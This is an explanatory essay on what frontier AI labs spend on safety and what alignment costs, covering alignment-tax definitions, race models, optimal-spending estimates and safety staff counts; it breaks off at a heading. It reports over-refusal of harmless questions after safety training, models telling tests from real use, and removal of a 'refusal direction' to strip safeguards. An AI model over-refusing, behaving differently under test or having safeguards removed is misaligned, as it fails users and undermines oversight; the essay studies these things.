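# What frontier AI labs spend on safety, in money, staff, compute and testing time, and what it shows about the cost of alignment

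## What alignment cost is and which parts of it an organization bears

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Part of the money, staff and time they put into safety goes to alignment, which means making a system act as its developers and users intend. The alignment cost is the extra money or time a lab needs compared with building a similar system without that work. Researchers usually measure it by testing how much worse a model performs after safety training.

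On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The delay didn't lower any benchmark scores, so the usual way of measuring alignment cost would put it at zero, even though Anthropic clearly gave something up by waiting.

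### Aligned compared with what?

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. "Safety tax" and "alignment cost" mean roughly the same thing. Measuring this cost requires comparing the aligned system with the best unaligned system the developer could have built for the same purpose, so a lab's total spending on a model is not enough to work it out. The Alignment Forum's entry, by markovial and Dakara, describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning the system and may as well do it. With the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. People generally expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

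The idea goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2016 about "prosaic" AI, meaning very capable systems built with known techniques and no new insight into how intelligence works. He argued that developers could keep such systems safe by handicapping them, for instance by never letting them act on their own. But developers who skipped the handicap would gain an economic advantage, and a few of them might quickly overtake a careful majority.

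This leads to what he called competitiveness, one of the requirements he set for alignment research early in 2017. Safe methods should produce systems about as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. He pointed out that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI if you are content to build a spreadsheet, so what matters is how much you have to sacrifice. He defined success as the share of resources going to alignment shrinking towards zero as systems grow more powerful. Total alignment cost may still rise, but more slowly than other costs.

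The competitiveness standard is strict for two reasons. First, people can recognise a roughly competitive method but find it very hard to judge how far an uncompetitive one falls short, so they tend to become optimistic. Second, a developer that adopts a high-cost method alone will fall behind its competitors. Christiano granted that society would eventually accept some alignment cost, but a higher cost makes the necessary agreement harder to reach.

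The forum's entry summarises two responses to the alignment tax that Christiano distinguished in his 2019 talk *Current work in AI alignment* (published in 2020). One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to accept it or arranging for groups of them to accept it together. The other is to reduce it, by favouring algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align.

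The right response depends on how large the alignment cost is, and informed people disagree widely about that. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, no lab could bear the alignment cost alone, however willing it was.

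Safety may put a lab at less of a competitive disadvantage than Christiano's reasoning suggests. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have the same effect. If so, a lab would get part of its alignment cost back in talent and sales. This is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company as its chief executive, and he gives no figures.

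### Leike's three taxes

So far, "cost" has meant anything a developer might lose. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, divided it into three kinds. The division is useful because each kind corresponds to something a company could in principle count. Carmaking has an everyday example of each.

**Performance tax** is the loss of ability in the finished product. Reinforced doors make a car heavier, and it burns more fuel on every trip. For a model, researchers compare scores before and after alignment. *SAVeR²* (2026), which concerns models that reason at length before answering, writes the change as

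Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the model's weights before safety training, θ for the weights afterwards, and J for performance on reasoning tasks. If Δ is negative, the drop is the tax. If it is zero or positive, there is no tax.

Leike also proposed converting the loss into money. If the aligned model can recover its old score by using T percent more compute (processing power) when it answers, the tax is T percent. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100 percent. For a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives the tax as 40 percent, but this looks like a slip. Average compute is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original, so the tax is 30 percent.

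**Development tax** is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, compute, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 retrained to follow instructions. His "pretty rough" guess was that its total development cost was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's. Most of that did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort, though he expected labs to put bigger teams on bigger models.

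**Time-to-deployment tax** is the delay that alignment work adds before a model can be released. Leike writes that this work took about nine months for GPT-3, and that by 2022 OpenAI could do it in three months because it reused data and code. He didn't expect the saving to last, because at some point people will no longer be able to judge a model's work reliably. The old methods will then not be enough, and the lab will have to delay release while it develops new ones.

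Leike measures time-to-deployment tax from when a pretrained model exists, but Anthropic postponed the pretraining itself, so by his wording its six-week delay doesn't count. That definition seems too narrow. It is more useful to include anything that delays a release for the sake of alignment. Even then, the six weeks might not count in full, because a lab might make up the time before release. The staff Anthropic moved onto the work belong under development tax, and the part of the delay that serves security isn't an alignment cost in the narrow sense.

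### A small tax of one kind can hide a large one of another

InstructGPT shows how much the taxes can differ for a single model. An early version did worse on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI mostly reversed the losses by mixing pretraining data into the later training. Customers then preferred the result. In human evaluations, people on average favoured a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) over the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to imitate. The performance tax was negative on that measure, but OpenAI had still paid for the work and waited nine months.

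Using a raw pretrained model as the baseline makes alignment look somewhat better than it should. Such a model only continues text and is awkward to use, so few customers would have wanted it. A stronger competitor would be a model with the same helpfulness training but no restrictions. Leike notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may also reduce performance.

More recent work often tries to reduce the performance tax through additional development effort. *SAVeR²* describes a three-stage procedure intended to improve safety without losing general ability: a warm-up that teaches the model to reason about safety, a selection of training examples of moderate difficulty, and a final round of training against rewards that a program can check. Designing and running these stages takes work that the formula above does not count, so a lab could do a great deal of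 it and still report a tax of zero.

Safety training that takes a developer little effort can also lower a model's performance. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) studied a two-step process in which reasoning training makes a model less safe and safety training then repairs the damage. The repair lowered accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Of the two sets of safety examples compared, DirectRefusal restored safety more effectively than SafeChain but lowered accuracy more. Its name suggests that it consists of flat refusals, which are probably among the easiest safety data to write. Benchmark scores also don't capture every loss. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reviews earlier findings that alignment training narrows the range of a model's outputs and makes its confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right.

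A low performance tax can also mean that the safety work did very little. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four openly available models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English. In one model, Qwen3, the loss was small in some languages because the safeguards were failing to engage.

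That experiment is also relevant to who bears a performance tax. Users bear it first, and some bear more of it than others. It affects the lab only when customers leave. Leike thought they might leave quickly because switching between models is easy, and he guessed that even a 10 percent performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He added that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

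Development and time taxes fall directly on the lab, whether or not customers notice them. They also matter more when there is no customer. Leike considered a lab that uses AI systems internally to do alignment research. If the compute for that research would normally come to 1 percent of the cost of developing the next model, even a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to only 11 percent. The lab could therefore tolerate a very inefficient aligned system, but it could less easily tolerate alignment research that arrives too late.

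### Where safety work enters the making of a model

Training a frontier model begins with pre-training, which uses large clusters of specialised chips to teach the model to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Safety work at this stage includes choosing the data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is now changing its pre-training data to improve alignment and assessing major new algorithms for safety before using them in training.

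Post-training then turns the result into something people can use. In the version Leike describes, staff collect prompts, write example answers and train the model to imitate them. Next, they collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as a reward for further training. Each step needs debugging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that gains in capability also increasingly come from post-training, so the same teams and chips may be serving both capability and alignment.

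The lab then tests the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A lab may also use the model internally before release, which carries its own risks if the model helps build its successor. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day restriction on that use. Safety work continues after release. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm.

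Performance taxes are easier to measure in post-training, where researchers can test the model before and after. When a lab filters its pre-training data, there is usually no unfiltered model to compare against, because labs don't want to pay for a second pre-training run just to measure the difference. Yoon and colleagues exclude data filtering from their definition. Published performance taxes therefore mostly cover post-training.

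### Four kinds of safety work

"Safety" at a lab covers at least four jobs, so a figure for safety staff or spending means little unless the reader knows which of them it includes.

| Kind of work | What it should prevent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model acting in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended | Training on human feedback; tests for deceptive behaviour |
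| Misuse safeguards | People using a capable model to do serious harm | Refusing questions about weapons; detecting attackers among users |
| Security | Outsiders stealing the weights or breaking into the lab's systems | Restricted computing clusters; fixing software flaws |
| Product moderation | Everyday output that breaks the product's content rules | Blocking sexual images; handling complaints |

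A model that did exactly what its user wanted would help a bomb-maker too, so success at alignment with users can increase the need for misuse safeguards. Those safeguards depend on security, because someone who stole a lab's weights could try to remove the model's refusals. Yoon and colleagues made their comparison models by removing a single "refusal direction" from the weights, which left most of the models' abilities intact.

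Even the word "alignment" is used loosely. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three meanings and argues that work advancing one can set back another. Much of the performance-tax research above concerns whether models refuse harmful requests, which the table mostly classes as misuse safeguards and moderation. A finding that "alignment" reduces accuracy may therefore be weak evidence of what it takes to keep a model under its developers' control.

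Staff counts have the same problem. Mathur reports that Anthropic's reassigned employees are going to "alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards". All of them could be counted as safety staff, but counting alignment staff would require knowing how many went to each area. Comparing Anthropic with a rival would require checking whether the rival's total also includes the people who answer complaints about its chatbot.

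## How spending relates to cost and to willingness to pay

Spending on safety is price times quantity. If a lab with a budget of several billion dollars spends $50 million a year on safety, the total could be small because safety is cheap or because the lab is buying very little, so it doesn't establish how much the lab cares about safety. Willingness to pay, by contrast, is the most the lab would give up for a given gain in safety, whether or not it ever has to.

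### Three labs with the same accounts

In this example, which uses invented figures, a unit of safety is a reduction of one percentage point in the chance that a model causes a disaster. Three labs would each pay up to $100 million for a unit, but they face different conditions.

| Situation | Price of a point | What the lab buys | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is cheap | $10 million | All five points on offer | $50 million |
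| Safety is expensive | $50 million for the first, $400 million for each one after that | One point | $50 million |
| The lab doesn't know what to buy | Unknown | Exploratory research that may not help | $50 million |

The three labs value safety equally and their accounts look the same. But the lab for which safety is cheap has removed all the risk it could, the lab for which it is expensive has knowingly left most of the risk in place, and nobody knows how much risk is left at the lab that doesn't know what to buy. A lab less willing to pay for safety could also have the same accounts, because if it valued a point at only $60 million, it would still buy a single point at $50 million and stop.

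Even in theory, it is hard to say how much a lab must give up to reduce risk by a given amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. In one scenario, the lab moves chips from customers to safety research, more heavily in the early months, and customers lose about two months' worth of service over an 18-month period of very fast progress. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent if it started at 75 percent, and to 14 percent if it started at 25 percent. The same loss of service therefore reduces the risk by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, so each point takes about twice as much lost service when the starting risk is lower. Both starting risks are assumptions, and nobody knows the real one.

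### What would tell the stories apart

When a lab refuses a request for safety spending, the refusal gives an upper limit on its willingness to pay. If the safety team offers one more point for $400 million and the chief executive says no, the lab apparently values a point at less than $400 million. We can infer a lower limit when a lab gives up money for safety. If it holds back a finished model and loses $300 million in sales to gain two points, it values them at $150 million each or more.

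Safety teams' requests for resources also help to distinguish the three situations. If safety takes few resources, labs should rarely refuse these requests. If it takes many, there should be refused requests that state the amount needed. If the lab doesn't know what to spend on, there may be unspent money, or managers may approve projects without being able to say how much risk the projects will remove. OpenAI reportedly refused requests for compute from its own alignment researchers after pledging 20 percent of its compute to their work, which is evidence about the ceiling on spending, while the models that labs held back in 2026 are evidence about the floor.

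Managers may refuse to fund a safety project because they don't think it will work. If they believe $400 million would buy a tenth of a point, they are refusing to pay $4 billion a point for safety, and plenty of people who care about safety would refuse too. To interpret a refusal, an outsider needs to know what the lab expected to get for the money, and labs seldom publish that.

### The limits of revealed preference

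This kind of inference, which economists call revealed preference, uses people's choices among alternatives as evidence of what they value. It works best when a purchase has one purpose and the buyer is free not to make it, but safety spending often meets neither condition.

Much safety spending also helps sales. Customers preferred InstructGPT to the raw GPT-3, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to train it. If such training cost $50 million and brought in $80 million, even a lab with no interest in safety would pay for it. Only spending beyond what the business needs is evidence of willingness to pay for safety, and even the lab may struggle to identify that portion. Gan notes that outsiders have difficulty distinguishing safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can make models more capable.

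Fixed costs distort comparisons between labs, and between years at one lab. Leike thought most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT didn't depend on the size of the model. Suppose a lab of any size needs $40 million of testing equipment and staff. If its research budget grows from $400 million to $4 billion, the safety share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, although the lab is no less willing to pay.

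A lab may also have little choice about what it spends. Spending that a law requires mostly shows that the lab would rather comply than face the penalty. After a serious incident, a lab may have to spend heavily to keep its customers or stop a regulator from stepping in. Spending that goes beyond what is required, or that comes before anyone forces the lab to act, is better evidence of its willingness to pay.

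Announcements are weaker evidence than spending, because a lab can improve its reputation with a promise and put off the cost. Public support for regulation is also ambiguous evidence. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, political economist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may back common rules because such rules ease the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A lab might happily pay for safety if its competitors had to pay as well, but refuse to pay for it alone. Its behaviour in a race would then show only what it is willing to pay alone.

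### A model of the race

The best-known formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers it by one unit, and the team with the highest score wins.

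The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

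Suppose *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

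Two teams would therefore choose full safety, and five teams would choose only 0.4.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, the equilibrium is *s* = *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams choose more safety because they would probably win anyway, so they have less to gain from reducing it. When *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 against one rival and 0.3 against four.

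If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over its closest rival matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is that advantage. For example, *e* could be 1, the leader's capability 1.5 and the rival's 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 1.1, and the rival could beat it with a safety level just below 0.1. The rival would then have almost a 10 percent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. So the leader chooses 0.3, and the rival can only tie, even with no precautions. If the rival's capability were 0.6, the leader could choose 0.9.

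| What the teams know | Safety of a team with capability 1.5, two teams | The same, five teams | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 0.75 | 0.30 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 0.30 if the closest rival has 1.2; 0.90 if it has 0.6 | Same | 42% | 67% |

The chances of disaster come from putting these numbers into the paper's formulas, which average over all the capabilities the teams might have. When everyone's capability is public, extra teams raise the chance of disaster by making a close rival more likely. The leader's average advantage falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

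Enmity between teams also has a large effect on the chance of disaster. With five teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers that chance from 60 to 20 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows its own capability or everyone's, the chance falls from 67 to about 45 percent.

Some patterns in the table have exceptions. Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capability, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

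The teams in the table have the same payoffs throughout, so a team with a capability of 1.5 drops from full safety to a safety level of 0.3 only because it has more rivals or knows more about them. Its low safety level is therefore a poor measure of how much it wants to avoid a disaster.

### What the race model leaves out

The model has no budgets, customers or laws. Teams choose once and can't invest in becoming more capable. They also know exactly how much risk each precaution removes, so the model doesn't cover a lab that doesn't know what to buy.

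Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to two other assumptions. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. If luck plays a larger part, public information often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can cause one too, the risk rises, because losers tend to cut the most corners and each team can leave some of the work of preventing disaster to the others.

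A model in which labs choose only once is seriously limited, because labs can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. If their capabilities get ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. In these, racing always persists when the danger is low, and a strategy of restraint replaces it when the danger is high. At levels in between, either can happen. Two self-interested firms can therefore hold back without a government forcing them to, if the danger is high enough.

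Secrecy also has a different effect in this model, making restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. A model in which firms react to each other seems closer to how labs behave than one in which each makes a single blind choice. But safety advances at a fixed rate in this model, so firms can choose how long to wait for it but can't speed it up by spending more.

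*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to quantifying willingness to pay, both for labs in a race and for labs bound by a common rule. Its measure is how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it, expressed as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when the risk is small. When three labs race, each requires a reduction of 8.3 percent. If one rule binds all three, 0.25 percent is enough, about a thirty-third as much. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for arriving early, but a racing lab also counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The reduction each racing lab requires is 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four.

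These numbers illustrate how the mechanism could work and don't measure any real lab. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model's labs would put half their compute into capability research, and took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Still, the gap is so large that a lab's refusal to slow down unilaterally is poor evidence of what it would accept as part of a group.

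Similarly, a lab's decision to stay in the race doesn't prove that it thinks the prize is worth the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Once there are enough firms in the model, they keep racing even though each expects that achieving AGI would leave it worse off. A catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so each firm may as well try to win.

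There is a little evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and there were signs that falling behind also made them more likely to choose it.

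The researchers planned to test the effects of the risk level and of people's attitudes to risk, and found no effect of either. They looked for effects of rivalry afterwards, so those findings need repeating. In the experiment, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster in the race models hits everyone.

### How much should society spend?

If labs in a race spend less on safety than they would like, their budgets are a poor guide to the right amount. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate that amount from the value people place on their own lives. US government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

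A person in the model divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction. The best share to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their yearly consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with cautious values: 0.01 for *η*, 1 percent for *δ* and 180 for *V*. They multiply to 1.8 percent, so even this rough version suggests spending nearly 2 percent of GDP.

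The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the main case, there is a 1 percent risk, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion, so 15.8 percent is far more than any lab's safety budget.

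Jones's estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the initial risk gives 8.3 percent of GDP, and doubling it gives 23.2 percent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the estimate is 5.9 percent. The main case counts only people alive today, and giving some weight to one future generation raises the estimate to 29.5 percent.

The best share of GDP to spend on safety rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2 percent if spending a full year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, 15.8 percent if it would remove half, and 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent. Greater effectiveness justifies a larger budget up to a point, after which a smaller budget can remove most of the removable risk. A fall in safety spending could therefore mean that safety work has become more effective.

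Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the initial risk to 0.1 percent is enough to make optimal spending zero. Spending nothing can therefore be the right choice even for people who value life highly.

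The case for a large sum thus depends on how effective the spending is, which is the figure with the least evidence behind it. Jones tells Gilson (2026) that he can't give the exact right number. He also calculates what society as a whole should spend, not what is best for a lab's owners. They would receive only a small part of the benefit of preventing a disaster, so the best amount for them could be far less than the amount he calculates.

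### A third of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose a simpler rule in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). In the version *Science* published in 2024, they call on big technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to spending on capabilities. The comparison is loose, because safety would get half as much as capabilities if capabilities got the other two thirds.

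The proposal covers more than alignment, since it includes research on bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and defences against misuse, as well as on honesty, reliability and how models work inside. The paper supports the figure by citing the stakes and an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. It doesn't calculate what a third would achieve, whereas Jones tries to do this for his percentages.

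The proposal is therefore open to the objection that a fixed share measures effort, not safety. A lab could reach a third by relabelling work it already does, or by funding research that produces nothing useful. More money may also bring rapidly diminishing returns. In his race model, Gan assumes that quadrupling the share of compute used for safety makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

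A lab might even use the extra safety as a reason to go faster. When every lab in that model has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, capability research grows from 50 percent of compute to all of the remaining 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on the speed of research would bring it to 4.1 percent. The labs can speed up this much only because the model leaves out their income from customers, who end up with no compute. Real labs need that income to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less.

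The best reply is that outsiders can check effort sooner than they can check safety. An auditor can look at budgets and computing records this year, although how some items are labeled will be open to argument. Nobody yet has a reliable way to certify that a very capable model is safe. A lab that doesn't know which safety measures work also has to pay for research to find out, and a rule that rewarded only proven results would give it little reason to start.

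Bengio and colleagues want developers to produce safety cases as well as spend a minimum share on safety. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. A lab that had spent its third badly would struggle to make one. But a safety case is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and according to the paper, current tests can miss dangerous abilities. Until the tests improve, a minimum share seems worth having, as long as nobody treats meeting it as proof that a model is safe.

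## Counts of safety staff and safety papers

A rule that labs must put a minimum share of their effort into safety would require someone to measure that effort. Outsiders can't see what a lab pays its safety staff, but they have used LinkedIn profiles, job adverts and published papers as rough measures of how much labour goes into safety.

### 373 people at four labs

In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), Olson (2026) compares the labs' promises with their staffing. The labs declined to give her any numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees between them, so the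 people identified made up at most 3.4 percent of staff.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. That work included making AI tools follow human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis, so the count of 373 people covers much more than alignment.

The firm also leaned towards counting people as safety staff. It looked among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug hunters are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees. But the search would miss a safety engineer with an outdated profile or none, and Olson expects it missed some staff at every lab.

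OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. xAI didn't respond. Even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true fraction would still be only about 7 percent. Olson takes the labs' silence as a hint that safety may not be the priority they claim. That seems a little strong, since the labs are secretive about most things. But a headcount with a clear definition would reveal little to rivals, and publishing one would make the labs' objection more convincing.

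Anthropic is the only lab for which the column gives a separate figure, 119. Olson's earlier column, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), gives the company's size a month before, so safety staff were about 6 percent of the total. That leaves 254 safety staff among at least 9,000 employees at the other three labs, or less than 3 percent, about half Anthropic's share. Some of that gap could come from how people describe themselves, because an engineer at a company known for safety has more reason to put "safety" in a profile.

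Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. Neither number is in the column, and Mentat gives no source for the OpenAI number.

The xAI number matches a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told the reporters that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. The count excludes other people at xAI who were responsible for product safety and the model's behaviour.

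xAI began recruiting more safety staff after its chatbot, Grok, produced a wave of sexualised images of real people. One of the advertised jobs involved building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. That is mostly product moderation. xAI could fill many such posts and report a much larger safety headcount without adding anyone to work on cyberweapons.

### Estimating staff from research agendas

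The labs have far fewer safety staff in a September 2025 count of the whole AI safety field. It lists 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent. Anthropic's figure is about a third of Glass.ai's figure from six months later.

Most of that difference probably comes from the definition. The field count included only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Its author estimated how many people it would take to produce the labs' research agendas and publications. The count excludes most security staff and content moderators, as well as safety researchers whose work the lab never publishes.

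Readers who knew the field objected that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were surprisingly small. The author accepted that they might be too low, because both labs had been growing quickly and many of their staff might work on safety only some of the time. Another objection was that the project counted people at organisations known for safety, and so missed researchers elsewhere who do the same work under another name. Other counts were too high. A researcher at one policy centre in the dataset thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

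On these figures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta together employed about 90 of the world's 620 technical safety researchers, or one in seven. If they actually employed three times as many, the world total would also be higher, and their share would be about a third. Even the rough share of the field that works at these labs is therefore uncertain.

The count also produced an estimated growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical safety staff worldwide. The dataset lists each organisation's founding year and only one staff estimate, so it can show new organisations joining the field, but not whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety team grew.

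### One lab, four fractions

The count of Anthropic's safety staff depends heavily on the definition used. The table uses 40 for technical safety researchers, 119 for safety staff of all kinds and 2,000 for all employees. Its figure of 500 for research staff is invented.

| Who counts as safety staff | Share of 2,000 employees | Share of 500 research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 technical safety researchers | 2% | 8% |
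| 119 people in any kind of safety work | 6% | 24% |

The highest fraction is twelve times the lowest, though all of them are for Anthropic. If Anthropic had 1,000 research staff, the 24 percent figure would fall to 12 percent. The two safety staff counts used as numerators are also six months apart, so hiring could explain a small part of the difference between them.

A critic could truthfully say that 2 percent of the company works on technical safety, and a spokesperson could use the same records to say that the 119 safety staff equal 24 percent of the 500 research staff. The 24 percent compares unlike groups, because some of the 119 do security or other work outside research and so don't belong among the 500. That makes it a poor match for the one-third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for, though the two figures sound close.

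The 8 percent figure is the most useful kind for judging the cost of alignment because it compares people trying to make models safe with all research staff, and Christiano's test of competitiveness is about the share of resources alignment needs. Including salespeople and lawyers would blur that comparison. However, 8 percent is also the fraction that depends on a number the labs don't publish.

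Even a precise figure for the fraction of staff working on safety would not measure how much each person achieves. Olson cites as a sign of thin staffing that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" describing how Claude should behave. Her column also mentions that a core team of about a dozen, out of some 4,000 people at DeepMind, did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize. A small team may be a sign of neglect or may be all the job needs, and headcount alone is not enough to tell which. Headcount also doesn't measure how much compute the team has.

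### Hiring and departures

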